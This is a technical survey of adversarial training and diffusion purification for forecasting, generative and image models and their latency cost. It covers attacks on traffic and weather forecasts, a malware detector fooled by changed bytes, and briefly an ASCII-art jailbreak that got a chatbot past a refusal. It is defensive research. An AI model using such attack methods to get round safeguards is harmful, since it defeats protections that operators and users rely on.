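# Adversarial training and adversarial purification for generative and forecasting models, and their cost in real-time services

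## Attacks on generative and forecasting models, and what a real-time service requires

Adversarial training and adversarial purification are two ways to protect a machine-learning model against inputs that someone has altered to make it fail. In adversarial training, developers train the model on such inputs so that it learns to handle them. In adversarial purification, they leave the model unchanged and add a second model that cleans every input first. Most of the research on both methods concerns image classifiers, which label pictures. There is less research, and it is more recent, on generative models, which write text or make images, and on forecasting models, which predict quantities such as traffic speed or rainfall.

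In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph-Based Traffic Forecasting*, Zhang (2026) simulated an attack on a model that predicts road speeds in the San Francisco Bay Area from the recent readings of 325 sensors. Zhang lowered the readings on a five-sensor stretch of freeway, and at the sensors next to it, from 68.7 to 58.6 miles per hour, a drop that looks like the start of ordinary congestion. The real traffic was moving at 68.1 mph, but the undefended model forecast a jam at 31 mph. A copy that Zhang had adversarially trained on the same attack still forecast 53.9 mph, which lengthens the predicted journey over a five-mile stretch by 26%. Zhang judges this enough for a navigation service to start sending drivers another way.

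Training helped, though not enough, and a navigation service has some time for a further check. Many services have much less. The question is whether adversarial training or purification can protect a generative or forecasting model that must nearly always answer by a deadline. There are three objections, each of which may hold for some kinds of service but not others: adversarial training takes a lot of computing and protects mainly against attacks like those used in training; purification delays every request, and a real-time service has no time to spare; and attackers who know about the defence get round it. Testing these objections requires defining some terms.

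### What the attacker can change, and what the attacker knows

An adversarial example is an input deliberately changed, often imperceptibly, to make a model give a wrong or harmful output. Any test has to limit the change, since an attacker who may replace the whole input can always change the answer. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, write the limit as D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where x is the original input, x′ the altered one, D a measure of the distance between them, and ε the perturbation budget. For images, D is usually the largest change to any single colour value. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, use the customary budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, and 4/255 for the larger pictures of ImageNet. Colour values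 run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets each one move by up to eight levels.

Sensor data need a different perturbation budget. *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting Models* (Liu, Liu and Jiang, 2022) limits the attacker to altering at most η sensors and changing their readings by at most ε. Altering a tenth of the sensors in this way raised the model's mean error across the network from 1.975 to 6.13. Zhang objects that a small ε is a leftover from image research, since someone who controls a road sensor can report any speed the hardware allows. On this view, the real constraints are how many sensors that person can reach and whether the false readings agree with those of neighbouring sensors. Carlini and colleagues had already conceded much of this. They defend the simple budget because a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail in more realistic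 conditions, though passing does not rule out failure there.

The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the budget. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker knows everything about the system, including the model's architecture. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing and can at most send queries and read the answers. Grey-box attacks fall between the two. An attacker can also build an adversarial example on a substitute model and only then try it on the target, hoping that it transfers.

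Fenaux and colleagues call white-box access unrealistic for most deployed systems, because companies guard their parameters. Weather forecasting is an exception, according to *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025), because the developers of the leading AI weather models generally publish them. Even when parameters are secret, models are less protected than they appear. Fenaux and colleagues ran nine transfer attacks against 181 image classifiers and found that attacks on defended models work better when the attacker's substitute model is also defended. Earlier benchmarks used only undefended substitutes and understated the loss of accuracy by a factor of up to 3.73.

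An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs with full knowledge of the defence in use. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) adds that the attack must come after the defenders have fixed every detail, and that any later change requires a new test. Ready-made attacks can fail even when the model is still vulnerable. Most of them follow the model's gradient, which shows which small change to the input would do most harm, so a defence that merely scrambles the gradient will look strong even though the harmful inputs still exist. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen published defences whose inventors had all attempted adaptive testing. A robustness figure from a non-adaptive attack is therefore best read as an upper bound, and the true robustness may be much lower.

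### What an attack aims at

An attack on a model that outputs a label is simple to score. It succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label, or a particular one if the attacker is aiming for it. Clean accuracy is the share of correct outputs on ordinary inputs, and robust accuracy is the share on attacked inputs. Even for labels, robust accuracy is an estimate, because nobody can test every change within the budget.

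Most prompts to a language model have no single right answer. The attacker may want a reply that the developer trained the model to refuse, or may plant instructions in a document that the model will read. The limit ε also carries over poorly, because words do not vary in steps of 1/255 as pixel values do. NIST gives the example of a chatbot that refused a forbidden term in plain text but answered when the term was drawn in ASCII art, a picture built from keyboard characters. The drawing changed almost every character but kept the meaning. Testers usually count how many harmful requests get a useful answer, so a person or another model has to judge each answer. Speech is closer to the image case. NIST also describes recordings that sound nearly the same as the original but that a transcription model turns into any sentence the attacker chooses.

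An attacker may want an image generator to produce a picture that the service forbids, or one that departs from what the user asked for. Son, Chien and Kim (2025), in *Trustworthy GenAI over 6G*, list ways to corrupt a diffusion model, the type behind many image generators. An attacker can disturb the vectors that carry the user's request into the model, or tamper with the schedule by which it removes noise. Tampering with the schedule requires access to the model's internals and does not fit the definition of an adversarial example. Here too, deciding whether an attack succeeded requires judging the picture.

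The easiest way to attack a forecasting model, described in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026), is to take an attack on a classifier and replace its measure of error with the squared error of the forecast. This attack makes the forecast as wrong as possible without controlling whether it is too high or too low. *INTARG* (2026) lists more specific goals, including steering a prediction towards a chosen value and pushing it consistently too high or too low. The motive can be financial. For example, *Detect, Repair and Audit* (2026) considers false electricity-meter readings that bias a demand forecast and so lead to bad decisions on the power market.

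Imgrund and colleagues' attack on GenCast, Google's generative diffusion model for weather forecasting, gives the attacker the most control over the error. For a chosen region and variable, such as wind speed around London, the attack searches for changes to the observations that push the forecast towards a chosen value. The changes must average to zero and stay within the natural noise of each measurement. By altering less than 0.1% of the measurements, they made GenCast predict extreme weather that was not coming. They also shifted the forecast path of Hurricane Katrina so that it missed New Orleans.

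The choice of score can hide such an attack. In another of Zhang's tests on the Bay Area network, the average error at the five targeted sensors rose from 1.9 to 6.1 miles per hour, but this raised the average across all 325 sensors by less than 0.07. An operator watching the network average would not notice the attack, and a defence scored on that average could look excellent even if it failed at the targeted sensors. "Robust accuracy" has no fixed meaning for forecasting and generative models, and a figure measured on photographs does not convert into an error in miles per hour or a number of refused requests.

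### Two defences, two ways of paying

Adversarial training adds adversarial examples, with their correct labels, to a model's training data. NIST notes that the developer generates these examples repeatedly during training, and that training against stronger attacks makes the model more resilient. It also notes that the method requires a lot of computation and usually reduces accuracy on clean inputs. The extra computation happens mainly before the service launches. Training changes the values of the model's parameters but not their number, so the finished model answers a request about as fast as an undefended one.

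Adversarial purification passes each input through a generative model, the purifier, which removes the perturbation before the protected model reads the input. The purifier is usually a diffusion model, which adds random noise to the input to mask the perturbation and then removes the noise in steps. Each step needs at least one network evaluation, meaning one pass of data through a neural network. An advantage of purification is that an operator can use it to protect a model they cannot retrain. But the operator normally cannot tell which inputs an attacker has altered, so they purify every input, which delays responses to honest users too.

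### Deadlines, slack and the slowest requests

Slack is the spare time between when an output is ready and its deadline, the time by which it must arrive. In *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) write it as S = d − f, where d is the deadline and f is the time the output is ready. Negative slack means a missed deadline. They report an object detector that normally took 15.2 milliseconds per image, leaving 14.8 milliseconds of slack before a 30-millisecond deadline. An availability attack, which makes a system slow or unreachable without necessarily making its output wrong, flooded the detector with phantom objects and raised its time to 41.4 milliseconds. A stealthier version raised it to only 24.0 milliseconds and caused no miss. A purifier that took 15 milliseconds would use up the slack on every image, even without an attack.

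Engineers look at tail latency because averages hide slow responses. They usually use p99, the response time that the slowest 1% of requests exceed. Throughput is the number of requests a system completes per second, and extra work on each request lowers it unless the operator adds machines. A reliability target sets a time limit and how often the system must meet it, for instance 99% of answers within two seconds. That may be enough for a chat assistant, but if 1% of frames are late on a camera that takes 30 frames a second, there is a late frame about every 3.3 seconds. Several late frames in a row are worse than the same number spread out, so Gu and colleagues recommend reporting the longest run of consecutive misses.

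Deadlines can also be hard or soft. A late output counts as a failure under a hard deadline, however accurate it is, but is only worth less under a soft one. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice assistants, gradually lowers the response-time score as the delay grows. The kind of deadline depends partly on the system around the model. For example, a vehicle has a softer deadline if it can slow down safely when a result is missing.

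### Time limits of four services

Driving perception has the tightest time limit of the four, at 30 milliseconds. This figure comes from a study of cars that drive themselves without a human ready to take over. At 30 metres per second, such a car covers 90 centimetres in 30 milliseconds. Gu and colleagues warn against treating the figure as universal, since the acceptable delay depends on speed, braking distance and the car's control system.

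For chat assistants, the usual measure is time to first token, where a token is a word or part of one. IETF's *LLM Benchmarking Terminology* (2026), a working draft, defines it as the time from the start of a request to the first piece of output. MLCommons (2026), which runs the MLPerf speed tests for AI hardware, sets limits on both this time and the time per later token. In the 2026 round, the limit on the first token applies at the 99th percentile. The Llama 2 figures are from older MLCommons data.

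| Model and scenario | Time to first token | Time per output token |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, earlier server limit | 2 s | 200 ms |
| GPT-OSS 120B, server | 3 s | 80 ms |
| GPT-OSS 120B, interactive | 2 s | 15 ms |
| DeepSeek-R1, server | 2 s | 80 ms |
| DeepSeek-R1, interactive | 1.5 s | 15 ms |

These are competition rules, and users may be less patient. Mondal and Gaikwad (2026), in *Benchmarking Workload Profiles for Large Language Model Serving*, a draft that has since lapsed, put the common goal for interactive services below 500 milliseconds. The per-token limits have tightened far more than the limits on the wait for the first token. This favors purification, because a purifier cleans the prompt once, before the model starts to write, and so adds delay only to the first token.

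Real-time response is harder for voice services because people leave so little time between turns. Across ten languages, the most frequent gap between speakers is between 0 and 200 milliseconds, according to *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (2026). *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) calculates an assistant's delay by adding the time it takes to detect that the caller has finished, complete the transcript, get the language model's first words, turn them into sound and play it. *HEART* (2026) allows about 500 milliseconds for the language model, 150 to 300 for the steps before it and 100 to 200 for speech synthesis, for a total of 750 to 1,000. On a phone call, the line adds its own delay. ITU's *One-way transmission time* (2003) advises network planners to keep that delay under 400 milliseconds each way and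 warns that conversation can suffer well below that limit.

By the standard of human conversation, then, a voice assistant is already too slow before any defence is added. EVA-Bench counts a turn as late only from 2.75 seconds, or 4 seconds if the assistant has to call another program. By that standard the same assistant has nearly two seconds to spare, so whether there is time for purification depends on which standard the operator adopts.

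Control loops in networks and power grids have no comparable common latency limit. Son and colleagues studied a language model that picks the best position for a movable antenna from measurements of the radio channel. The model was right about 95% of the time before they perturbed the measurements, and its accuracy fell with each round of the attack. They mention strict latency constraints and say their defence may add delay, but give neither in milliseconds. The limit for each loop depends on how quickly conditions change, because a late correction acts on a state that no longer exists. Any claim that a defence is too slow for "network control" therefore needs to name the loop and its cycle time.

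Forecasts made at regular intervals allow the most time for computation. The road sensors in the two datasets that Liu and colleagues used report every five minutes. A model that only has to finish before the next readings arrive has up to 300 seconds, ten thousand times the time allowed for driving, though a navigation service may well want its forecast sooner.

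## How adversarial training works and what it costs

Ordinary training shows a model an example, measures how wrong the output is and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the error. Before each adjustment, adversarial training searches for the small change to the example that makes the error largest, and the model then learns from the altered version. This search provides the protection and accounts for most of the computation.

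### The objective and one training step

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, credit the standard formulation to Madry and colleagues, who published it in 2018:

min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_δ L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ], where ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here x is an input, y its correct answer, δ the perturbation added to x, and θ the model's parameters. The model's output on the altered input is f_θ(x + δ), and the loss L grows as that output gets worse. For a classifier, L is usually cross-entropy, which is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. The largest change to any single input value, ‖δ‖∞, must stay within the budget ε. E is the average over the training data.

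For each example, the inner max finds the permitted change δ that raises the loss L the most. The outer min then chooses the parameters that make the average of these worst-case losses as small as possible. The formula applies beyond images. L can be the squared error of a forecast or the time a model takes to answer, and δ can alter the vectors that represent words inside a language model.

Nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), a search in small steps. (Despite the name, the attack climbs: it descends on the negative of the loss.) Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used ten steps with a budget of 8/255 and a step size α of 2/255. One training step then goes as follows:

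1. Take a batch of images and add random noise within the budget.
2. Run the model on the noisy images, compute the loss, and work backwards through the network to get the gradient g, which shows how the loss responds to each colour value.
3. Move every colour value by α in the direction that raises the loss, and pull back any value that has left the budget: δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(g), −ε, ε).
4. Repeat 2 and 3 until the attack has taken its K steps.
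5. Keep the altered images fixed, compute the loss against the correct labels, and adjust the parameters to lower it.

Suppose the random noise has raised one colour value by three levels out of 255, and raising it further always increases the loss. The first attack step takes the change to five levels and the second to seven. The third would take it to nine, so the clip brings it back to eight. Because the formula uses only the sign of the gradient, a value that barely affects the output moves as far as one that affects it a lot. Ten steps of two levels can move any value across its whole permitted range.

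Papers on image generators, and on some forecasting models, often use "adversarial loss" to mean the loss from a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN trains a generator to produce samples and a discriminator to tell them from real data. The adversarial loss rewards the generator when the discriminator mistakes its samples for real data, which makes its output more realistic. Adversarial training, as the term is used here, searches for altered inputs afresh on every batch and trains the model to give correct output on them, without a second network. Ordinary GAN training doesn't include such inputs, so the adversarial loss is no reason to expect a GAN to withstand them.

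### Counting the computation

A forward pass computes the model's output, and a backward pass computes gradients. Ordinary training needs one of each per batch. PGD adversarial training adds one of each for every attack step, so K attack steps bring the total to K + 1 of each per batch. With ten attack steps, training takes about 11 times as much computation as usual.

This rule of thumb is slightly too high. Bartoldson and colleagues measured their own training loop and found a factor of nine. A backward pass that updates the parameters takes about as much compute as two forward passes, but a backward pass for the attack takes only about as much as one, because it needs gradients for the image and not for the parameters. Ten attack steps, each with a forward and a backward pass, therefore take as much compute as 20 forward passes. The update adds the equivalent of six more, because their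 loss function, TRADES, compares the outputs on the altered and the original images, and one more pass over the originals brings the total to 27. Ordinary training takes three. By the same accounting, the plain objective above would take (20 + 3)/3, or about 7.7, times as much compute as ordinary training.

The amount of computation that ordinary training needs matters more than whether adversarial training multiplies it by eight or eleven. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training pictures, each 32 pixels square, yet Debenedetti and colleagues report that training one large network on it took more than 16 days on four Nvidia V100 processors. For ImageNet, *Generalist++* (2025) cut the attack from ten steps to three to save computation.

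### Cheaper variants and how they fail

The most obvious way to reduce computation is to take a single attack step, as in the fast gradient sign method, which cuts the K + 1 passes to two. "Free" adversarial training instead uses the gradients from each backward pass to update both the image and the parameters. It replays each batch several times so that the perturbation can build up, and trains for fewer epochs to compensate.

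Pan and Yao (2026) compared more than twenty methods under the same conditions in *FastAT Benchmark*. The CIFAR-10 results below are averages of three runs with ResNet-18, a small image classifier. Robust accuracy is accuracy against AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that includes refined versions of PGD.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
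| Multi-step PGD, with averaged parameters | 82.36% | 50.49% | 7,027 s |
| Single step, plain | 69.17% | 37.28% | 1,996 s |
| Single step, random start | 77.66% | 43.09% | 1,902 s |
| "Free" | 75.20% | 44.34% | 1,979 s |
| LIET, a refined single-step method | 80.68% | 49.99% | 2,605 s |

LIET, which Pan and Yao helped develop, scored within half a point of multi-step training in 37% of the time. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder image dataset, it did slightly better than multi-step training in less than half the time. This weakens the objection that adversarial training takes too much computing, at least for small classifiers. Some other remedies take more time than they save. One, which penalises gradients that change direction between neighbouring points, took longer than multi-step training on Tiny-ImageNet and produced a less robust classifier.

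Single-step training can also collapse through catastrophic overfitting. *SORA* (2026) describes robustness to multi-step attacks dropping to 0% within a few epochs (passes through the training data) while robustness to the single-step attack rises sharply. A single step works only if the gradient at the starting point reliably indicates how the loss changes nearby. Training can lower the loss by distorting the loss surface so that the step lands on a harmless input, even though harmful inputs remain close by. The same scrambling of gradients makes weak defences look strong in testing, but here the training itself causes it.

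Ordinary measurements do not reveal catastrophic overfitting. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), plain single-step training with a budget of 12/255 produced a classifier with 80.23% clean accuracy and 0.00% accuracy under AutoAttack. Adding a random start did not prevent the collapse, while two more elaborate variants kept 30% and 32%. The outcome also depends partly on chance. One method in Pan and Yao's comparison averaged 32.46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a standard deviation of 25 points across three runs, which they read as a sign of catastrophic overfitting. A developer who uses a fast method therefore has to test throughout training with a stronger attack than the one used to train the model.

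The cause of catastrophic overfitting is still under study. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) likens the collapse to a backdoor, where a model learns to react to a hidden trigger. Multi-step training has a milder problem, robust overfitting, which *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) describes as a gradual decline in robust accuracy. Developers can limit the damage by keeping the version of the model that did best on held-out attacked examples.

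### How much robustness more computing buys

Two studies of CIFAR-10 classifiers, in 2023 and 2024, concluded that scaling up adversarial training would not be enough on its own. Language models, by contrast, have improved steadily as developers spent more on them.

Debenedetti and colleagues trained 320 models, using more than 10,000 hours of processor time, and fitted a curve to the best results at each level of computation. Robust accuracy grew in proportion to computation raised to the power 0.01. On that curve, ten times the computation multiplies accuracy by 1.023, which would raise a model from 60% to about 61.4%, while the electricity bill grows almost ninefold. Their best model reached 60.14%. They also tried to reproduce an earlier result of 63.58% with the same settings and got 59.92%, so part of the published progress may depend on details missing from the papers.

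Their curve covers only a hundredfold range of computation, and they used at most one million synthetic training images, though they noticed that such images made extra computation pay off better. Bartoldson and colleagues followed this lead. They generated hundreds of millions of pictures with diffusion models and similar generators, and fitted a formula of the form

loss = A/N^a + B/D^b + E

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training images, and A, B, a, b and E are constants estimated from the training runs. More spending shrinks the first two terms but leaves E, so the formula has a floor. The formula also showed that earlier developers had used models too large for their training budgets. With a better balance, their best classifier reached 73.71% robust and 93.68% clean accuracy, about three points above the previous robustness record, after more than 10²¹ arithmetic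 operations.

The predicted ceiling was about 90% robust accuracy, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. To find out why, three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked pictures that their best model had got wrong. Average human accuracy came to 90.46%, on the assumption that people would get all the other pictures right. The attack's budget of 8/255 is meant to keep the correct answer unchanged, but the team judged 727 of the pictures invalid because the attack had blurred the object beyond recognition or turned it into something else. Excluding these pictures raises the model's robust accuracy to 79.49%. Three colleagues are a small sample, but the result suggests that part of the gap to 100% is due to a fault in the test. The team estimated that reaching human performance with the methods of the time would still take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000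 of the leading processors of 2024.

The record has barely moved since. When Bunzel (2026) analysed RobustBench, the public leaderboard for this research, in *VanillaBench*, it listed no model newer than 2024. The top CIFAR-10 entry in that analysis uses MeanSparse, a technique applied after training, and has 75.28% robust accuracy. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks the classifier by Bartoldson and colleagues first. In both rankings, about a quarter of attacks on the top model succeed. Pan and Yao say the leading scores may be too high, because a very large synthetic training set can contain images close to those in the test set.

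A recent result on text is more encouraging. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reports adversarial training of language models that classify messages as spam, continued until an attack that searches for harmful words succeeded less than 10% of the time. All 16 runs reached that threshold. Larger models needed more computation, but it was a smaller share of the computation used in their original training, falling from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. Resisting this one kind of attack is easier than withstanding AutoAttack. Training on a weaker attack that inserted random words failed at every model size, so here too the outcome depended on the quality of the inner search.

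### What the finished model costs to run

An adversarially trained model normally runs as fast as an undefended model of the same design, because the search for attacks happens only during training. Inferring the clean input at run time instead can take a lot of memory as well as computation (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025, *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*).

The choice of model can still add delay, because the most robust classifiers tend to be large. Debenedetti and colleagues report that a commonly used network needs 10.5 billion operations per picture and its largest relative needs 77.6 billion, so an operator who switches to the larger one does about seven times the work on every request. The scaling formula can help services with deadlines choose a smaller model. Bartoldson and colleagues calculate that a model half the optimal size can match the optimal-size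 model's loss with only about 10% more training computation. They also trained a classifier with 79 million parameters that was about a point more robust than the previous record holder, which had 267 million, on the same training budget.

### Lower accuracy on ordinary inputs

Papers on robust models usually report clean accuracy without a baseline from the same network under ordinary training. Bunzel supplied this comparison for 184 of the 186 adversarially trained classifiers on RobustBench.

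| Pictures and budget | Mean change in clean accuracy | Clean accuracy of the most robust model | Its robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | −7.6 points | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | −17.5 points | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | −8.5 points | 78.80% | 62.12% |

For about half of the classifiers, Bunzel found no published figure for the exact network and used one for a close relative instead. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 accuracy loss shrinks to 14.0 points and the other losses hardly change. The average clean accuracy of robust ImageNet classifiers rose from 62.56% for those published in 2019 to 77.35% for those from 2024. But only two classifiers in the collection beat their ordinary counterparts, each by less than half a point.

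Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. The average robust ImageNet classifier gets 46.7% of attacked images right. Suppose an undefended one gets almost none right. Adversarial training then reduces the total number of mistakes only if more than about 15% of inputs are attacks, and few services are attacked nearly that often. The usual argument for adversarial training is therefore that mistakes caused by attacks do much more damage than ordinary ones.

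### Attacks outside the training budget

The objective protects against the changes that δ covers but may not protect against other kinds. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) tests a large CIFAR-10 classifier trained against perturbations that were spread over the whole image and limited in overall size. When the attacker could instead change 20 of the 1,024 pixels by any amount, robust accuracy fell to 6.2% under the strongest attack. A smaller network trained on few-pixel attacks kept 31.9%. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, 2025), a study of 36 vision models, similarly reports that adversarial fine-tuning made a common image classifier more robust to structural changes in an image but not to changes in colour.

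Developers can train on several kinds of attack at once. Arce and colleagues replaced the single worst-case attack with a range of possible ones and report some protection against types not used in training. But nobody can list every future attack, and *Auto-ART* (2026) surveys a proposal for defences that keep adapting as new types appear. For adversarial training, adapting means running the attack search again, testing the result and replacing the model in service. An operator who runs a model for years should therefore budget for repeated training, which makes fast methods more important than they would be for a single run.

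### Magika, a detector in production

Google faced these drawbacks in Gmail, which uses Magika, a small neural network that recognises file types, to help send each attachment to the right malware scanner. A misrouted file may reach a scanner that isn't designed for its type. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) showed that changing 13 bytes was enough to fool Magika in 90% of cases across seven common formats, without affecting how the file worked. They then looked for a defence that Gmail could deploy.

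The team considered adversarial training as one possible defense. The public version of Magika was open to anyone, so they trained a private copy on ordinary files and on files altered to fool the public version. They limited the alterations to 5, 10 or 15 bytes. Accuracy on ordinary files was 99% without this training, 97% with a limit of 10 bytes and below 90% with 15. The drop from 99% to 97% triples the number of errors. The private copy resisted small changes, but attacks that changed more bytes than the training limit succeeded almost every time. Any such limit is arbitrary for malware, because the altered file doesn't have to look convincing to a person, and an attacker can change a thousand bytes if the program still runs.

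Nasr and colleagues dropped adversarial training because even a small loss of accuracy in a service of this size affects millions of users, and because a determined attacker could adversarially train a substitute model in the same way and use it to craft better attacks. But they tested only a basic version. They generated the altered files with the fixed public model, whereas the min-max objective requires using the model being trained, and they tried none of the refinements that have narrowed the accuracy gap for image classifiers. Their experiment shows that a large service can tolerate little loss of accuracy, but it is weaker evidence of how well adversarial training could work for Magika.

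Gmail instead scrambles each file with a secret key before the network reads it, using one round of AES encryption to mix the bytes in blocks of 16. Even an attacker with large computing resources then had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file, but it protects only against attacks prepared on other models. Someone who obtained the key and the private model could still attack that model directly.

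## How diffusion-based purification works

In adversarial training, developers have to choose which attacks to train the model on. A purifier usually learns from ordinary inputs alone, so its developers don't have to predict the attack. Almost all the measurements in this section come from image classifiers.

Purification is older than diffusion models. A purifier needs a model of what ordinary inputs look like, and researchers have tried each new kind of generative model in turn. Defense-GAN (2018) used a GAN, and PixelDefend (2018) used a model that generates a picture pixel by pixel. Later purifiers used energy-based models, which score how plausible a picture is and improve it in small random steps. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, compared several of these under an attack designed for purifiers. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 9% with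 PixelDefend and 54.9% with an energy-based purifier. On portraits, where the classifier had to tell whether the person wore glasses, it was 75% with the best GAN and 0% with a variational autoencoder, which compresses a picture and rebuilds it. Nie and colleagues attribute the weaknesses of earlier purifiers to three causes: GANs tend to miss some kinds of picture, energy-based models produce poor ones, and some purifiers involve too little randomness. They used a diffusion model for their own purifier, DiffPure, and most researchers have since done the same. Of the twelve purifiers from 2022 or later listed by Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, eleven use diffusion.

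### Adding noise and learning to remove it

A diffusion model learns to make pictures by learning to repair them. Developers add random noise to ordinary pictures and train a neural network to take it out again. The noising half, forward diffusion, follows a fixed recipe and needs no training. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, rescale colour values from 0–255 to the range from −1 to 1 and then add noise in 1,000 steps:

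x_t = √(1 − β_t) · x_(t−1) + √β_t · z

Here x_t is the picture after step t, and z is fresh Gaussian noise (random numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). β_t sets how much noise each step adds, and rises from 0.0001 at the first step to 0.02 at the last. Each step also scales down the pixel values slightly, so after 1,000 steps almost nothing but noise remains. Gaussian noise added to Gaussian noise is still Gaussian, so a developer can compute the picture at any step from the original in a single calculation.

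To train the network, the developer picks a picture and a step at random and adds the amount of noise set for that step. The network estimates the noise from the noisy picture and the step number. The developer then adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the squared difference between the estimate and the true noise. One network learns to handle all the noise levels, as the *Tutorial on Diffusion Models for Imaging and Vision* (2024) explains.

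Reverse diffusion starts from pure noise. At each step, it uses the network to estimate the noise in the image, removes a small part of that noise and adds a little fresh noise. Ho and colleagues' model needs 1,000 network evaluations to make one image.

Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020), in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*, turned the steps into a continuous process, with time running from 0 for a clean picture to 1 for pure noise. Their reverse process depends on the score, ∇ log p_t(x), which is the direction in which a noisy picture x would become more probable fastest. A network that estimates noise also supplies the score: reverse the sign of the estimate and divide by the standard deviation of the noise. *TARO* (2026) gives the same connection as Tweedie's formula:

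D(y, σ) = y + σ² ∇ log p_σ(y)

where y is a noisy picture, σ the standard deviation of its noise and D the denoised result. Removing noise therefore means moving towards more probable pictures. This is the reason to hope that a network trained on harmless random noise will also remove an attacker's perturbation, since both make a picture less probable.

### DiffPure step by step

DiffPure starts from the input that the service has received and takes it only part of the way to pure noise. The diffusion time t* sets how far, on the scale from 0 to 1. The procedure is as follows:

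1. Add noise to the input x_a in one calculation: x(t*) = √α(t*) · x_a + √(1 − α(t*)) · ε, where ε is Gaussian noise and α(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ β(s) ds).
2. Run the diffusion network on the noisy picture to get the score s at the current time t.
3. Go back in time by Δt = 0.001: x ← x + ½β(t)[x + 2s]Δt + √(β(t)Δt) · z.
4. Repeat 2 and 3 until t reaches 0.
5. Pass the result to the protected model.

In the third step, the x inside the bracket undoes the shrinking, the term 2s moves the picture towards more probable pictures, and z is fresh noise. Nie and colleagues used diffusion models that other teams had trained on ordinary pictures, so they trained neither the purifier nor the classifier on attacks. They also put DiffPure in front of adversarially trained classifiers, which raised robust accuracy further.

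With t* = 0.1 and the usual schedule, in which β rises linearly from 0.1 to 20 (*Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models*, 2022), the integral of β from 0 to 0.1 is 0.1 × 0.1 + 19.9 × 0.1²/2 = 0.1095, so α = e^(−0.1095) = 0.896. This scales the image by √0.896 = 0.947 and adds noise with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.896) = 0.322. A perturbation of 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1 becomes 16/255, or 0.063, on the scale from −1 to 1 used here, so the noise is about five times as large. In the original colour levels, the noise has a standard deviation of about 41, and the perturbation is at most 8.

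The same calculation for other diffusion times gives:

| Diffusion time t* | Picture multiplied by | Standard deviation of noise | The same in colour levels | Reverse steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.075 | 0.97 | 0.25 | 32 | 75 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 41 | 100 |
| 0.15 | 0.89 | 0.46 | 59 | 150 |
| 0.3 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 99 | 300 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 127 | 1,000 |

Comparing the noise with the perturbation one colour value at a time makes the noise look more effective than it is, because random noise values mostly cancel when a classifier combines them, whereas an attacker chooses changes that add up. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values. If the attacker moves every one by the full 8/255, the perturbation at t* = 0.1 is still about ten times the standard deviation of the noise, measured along the perturbation's direction. Noise alone cannot hide such an attack, so the defence depends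 heavily on the reverse process.

### The two theorems and the choice of t*

Nie and colleagues support the method with two theorems. The first compares p_t, the distribution of clean pictures after noising to time t, with q_t, the distribution of attacked pictures after the same noising. They prove that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, a measure of difference that is zero for identical distributions, decreases as t grows. This is intuitive, because at t = 1 both sets of pictures are almost entirely noise.

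The theorem shows that the two distributions get closer as noise is added, but not how quickly, so it does not establish that they are close at t* = 0.1. It also compares whole collections of pictures, so it gives no guarantee for any single one. A purified picture can look natural but belong to the wrong class, which Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) call purification error in *NADD*. They illustrate it with data in two clusters, centred at 1 and −1. If each cluster is a single point, noise moves a value from 1 past the midpoint about once in 600 tries at t* = 0.1 and about once in five at t* = 0.3. The reverse process usually returns a value that has crossed the midpoint to the wrong cluster.

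The second theorem limits how far the purified picture x̂ can end up from the clean original x:

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖ε_a‖ + √(e^(2γ) − 1) · C_δ + γ · C_s

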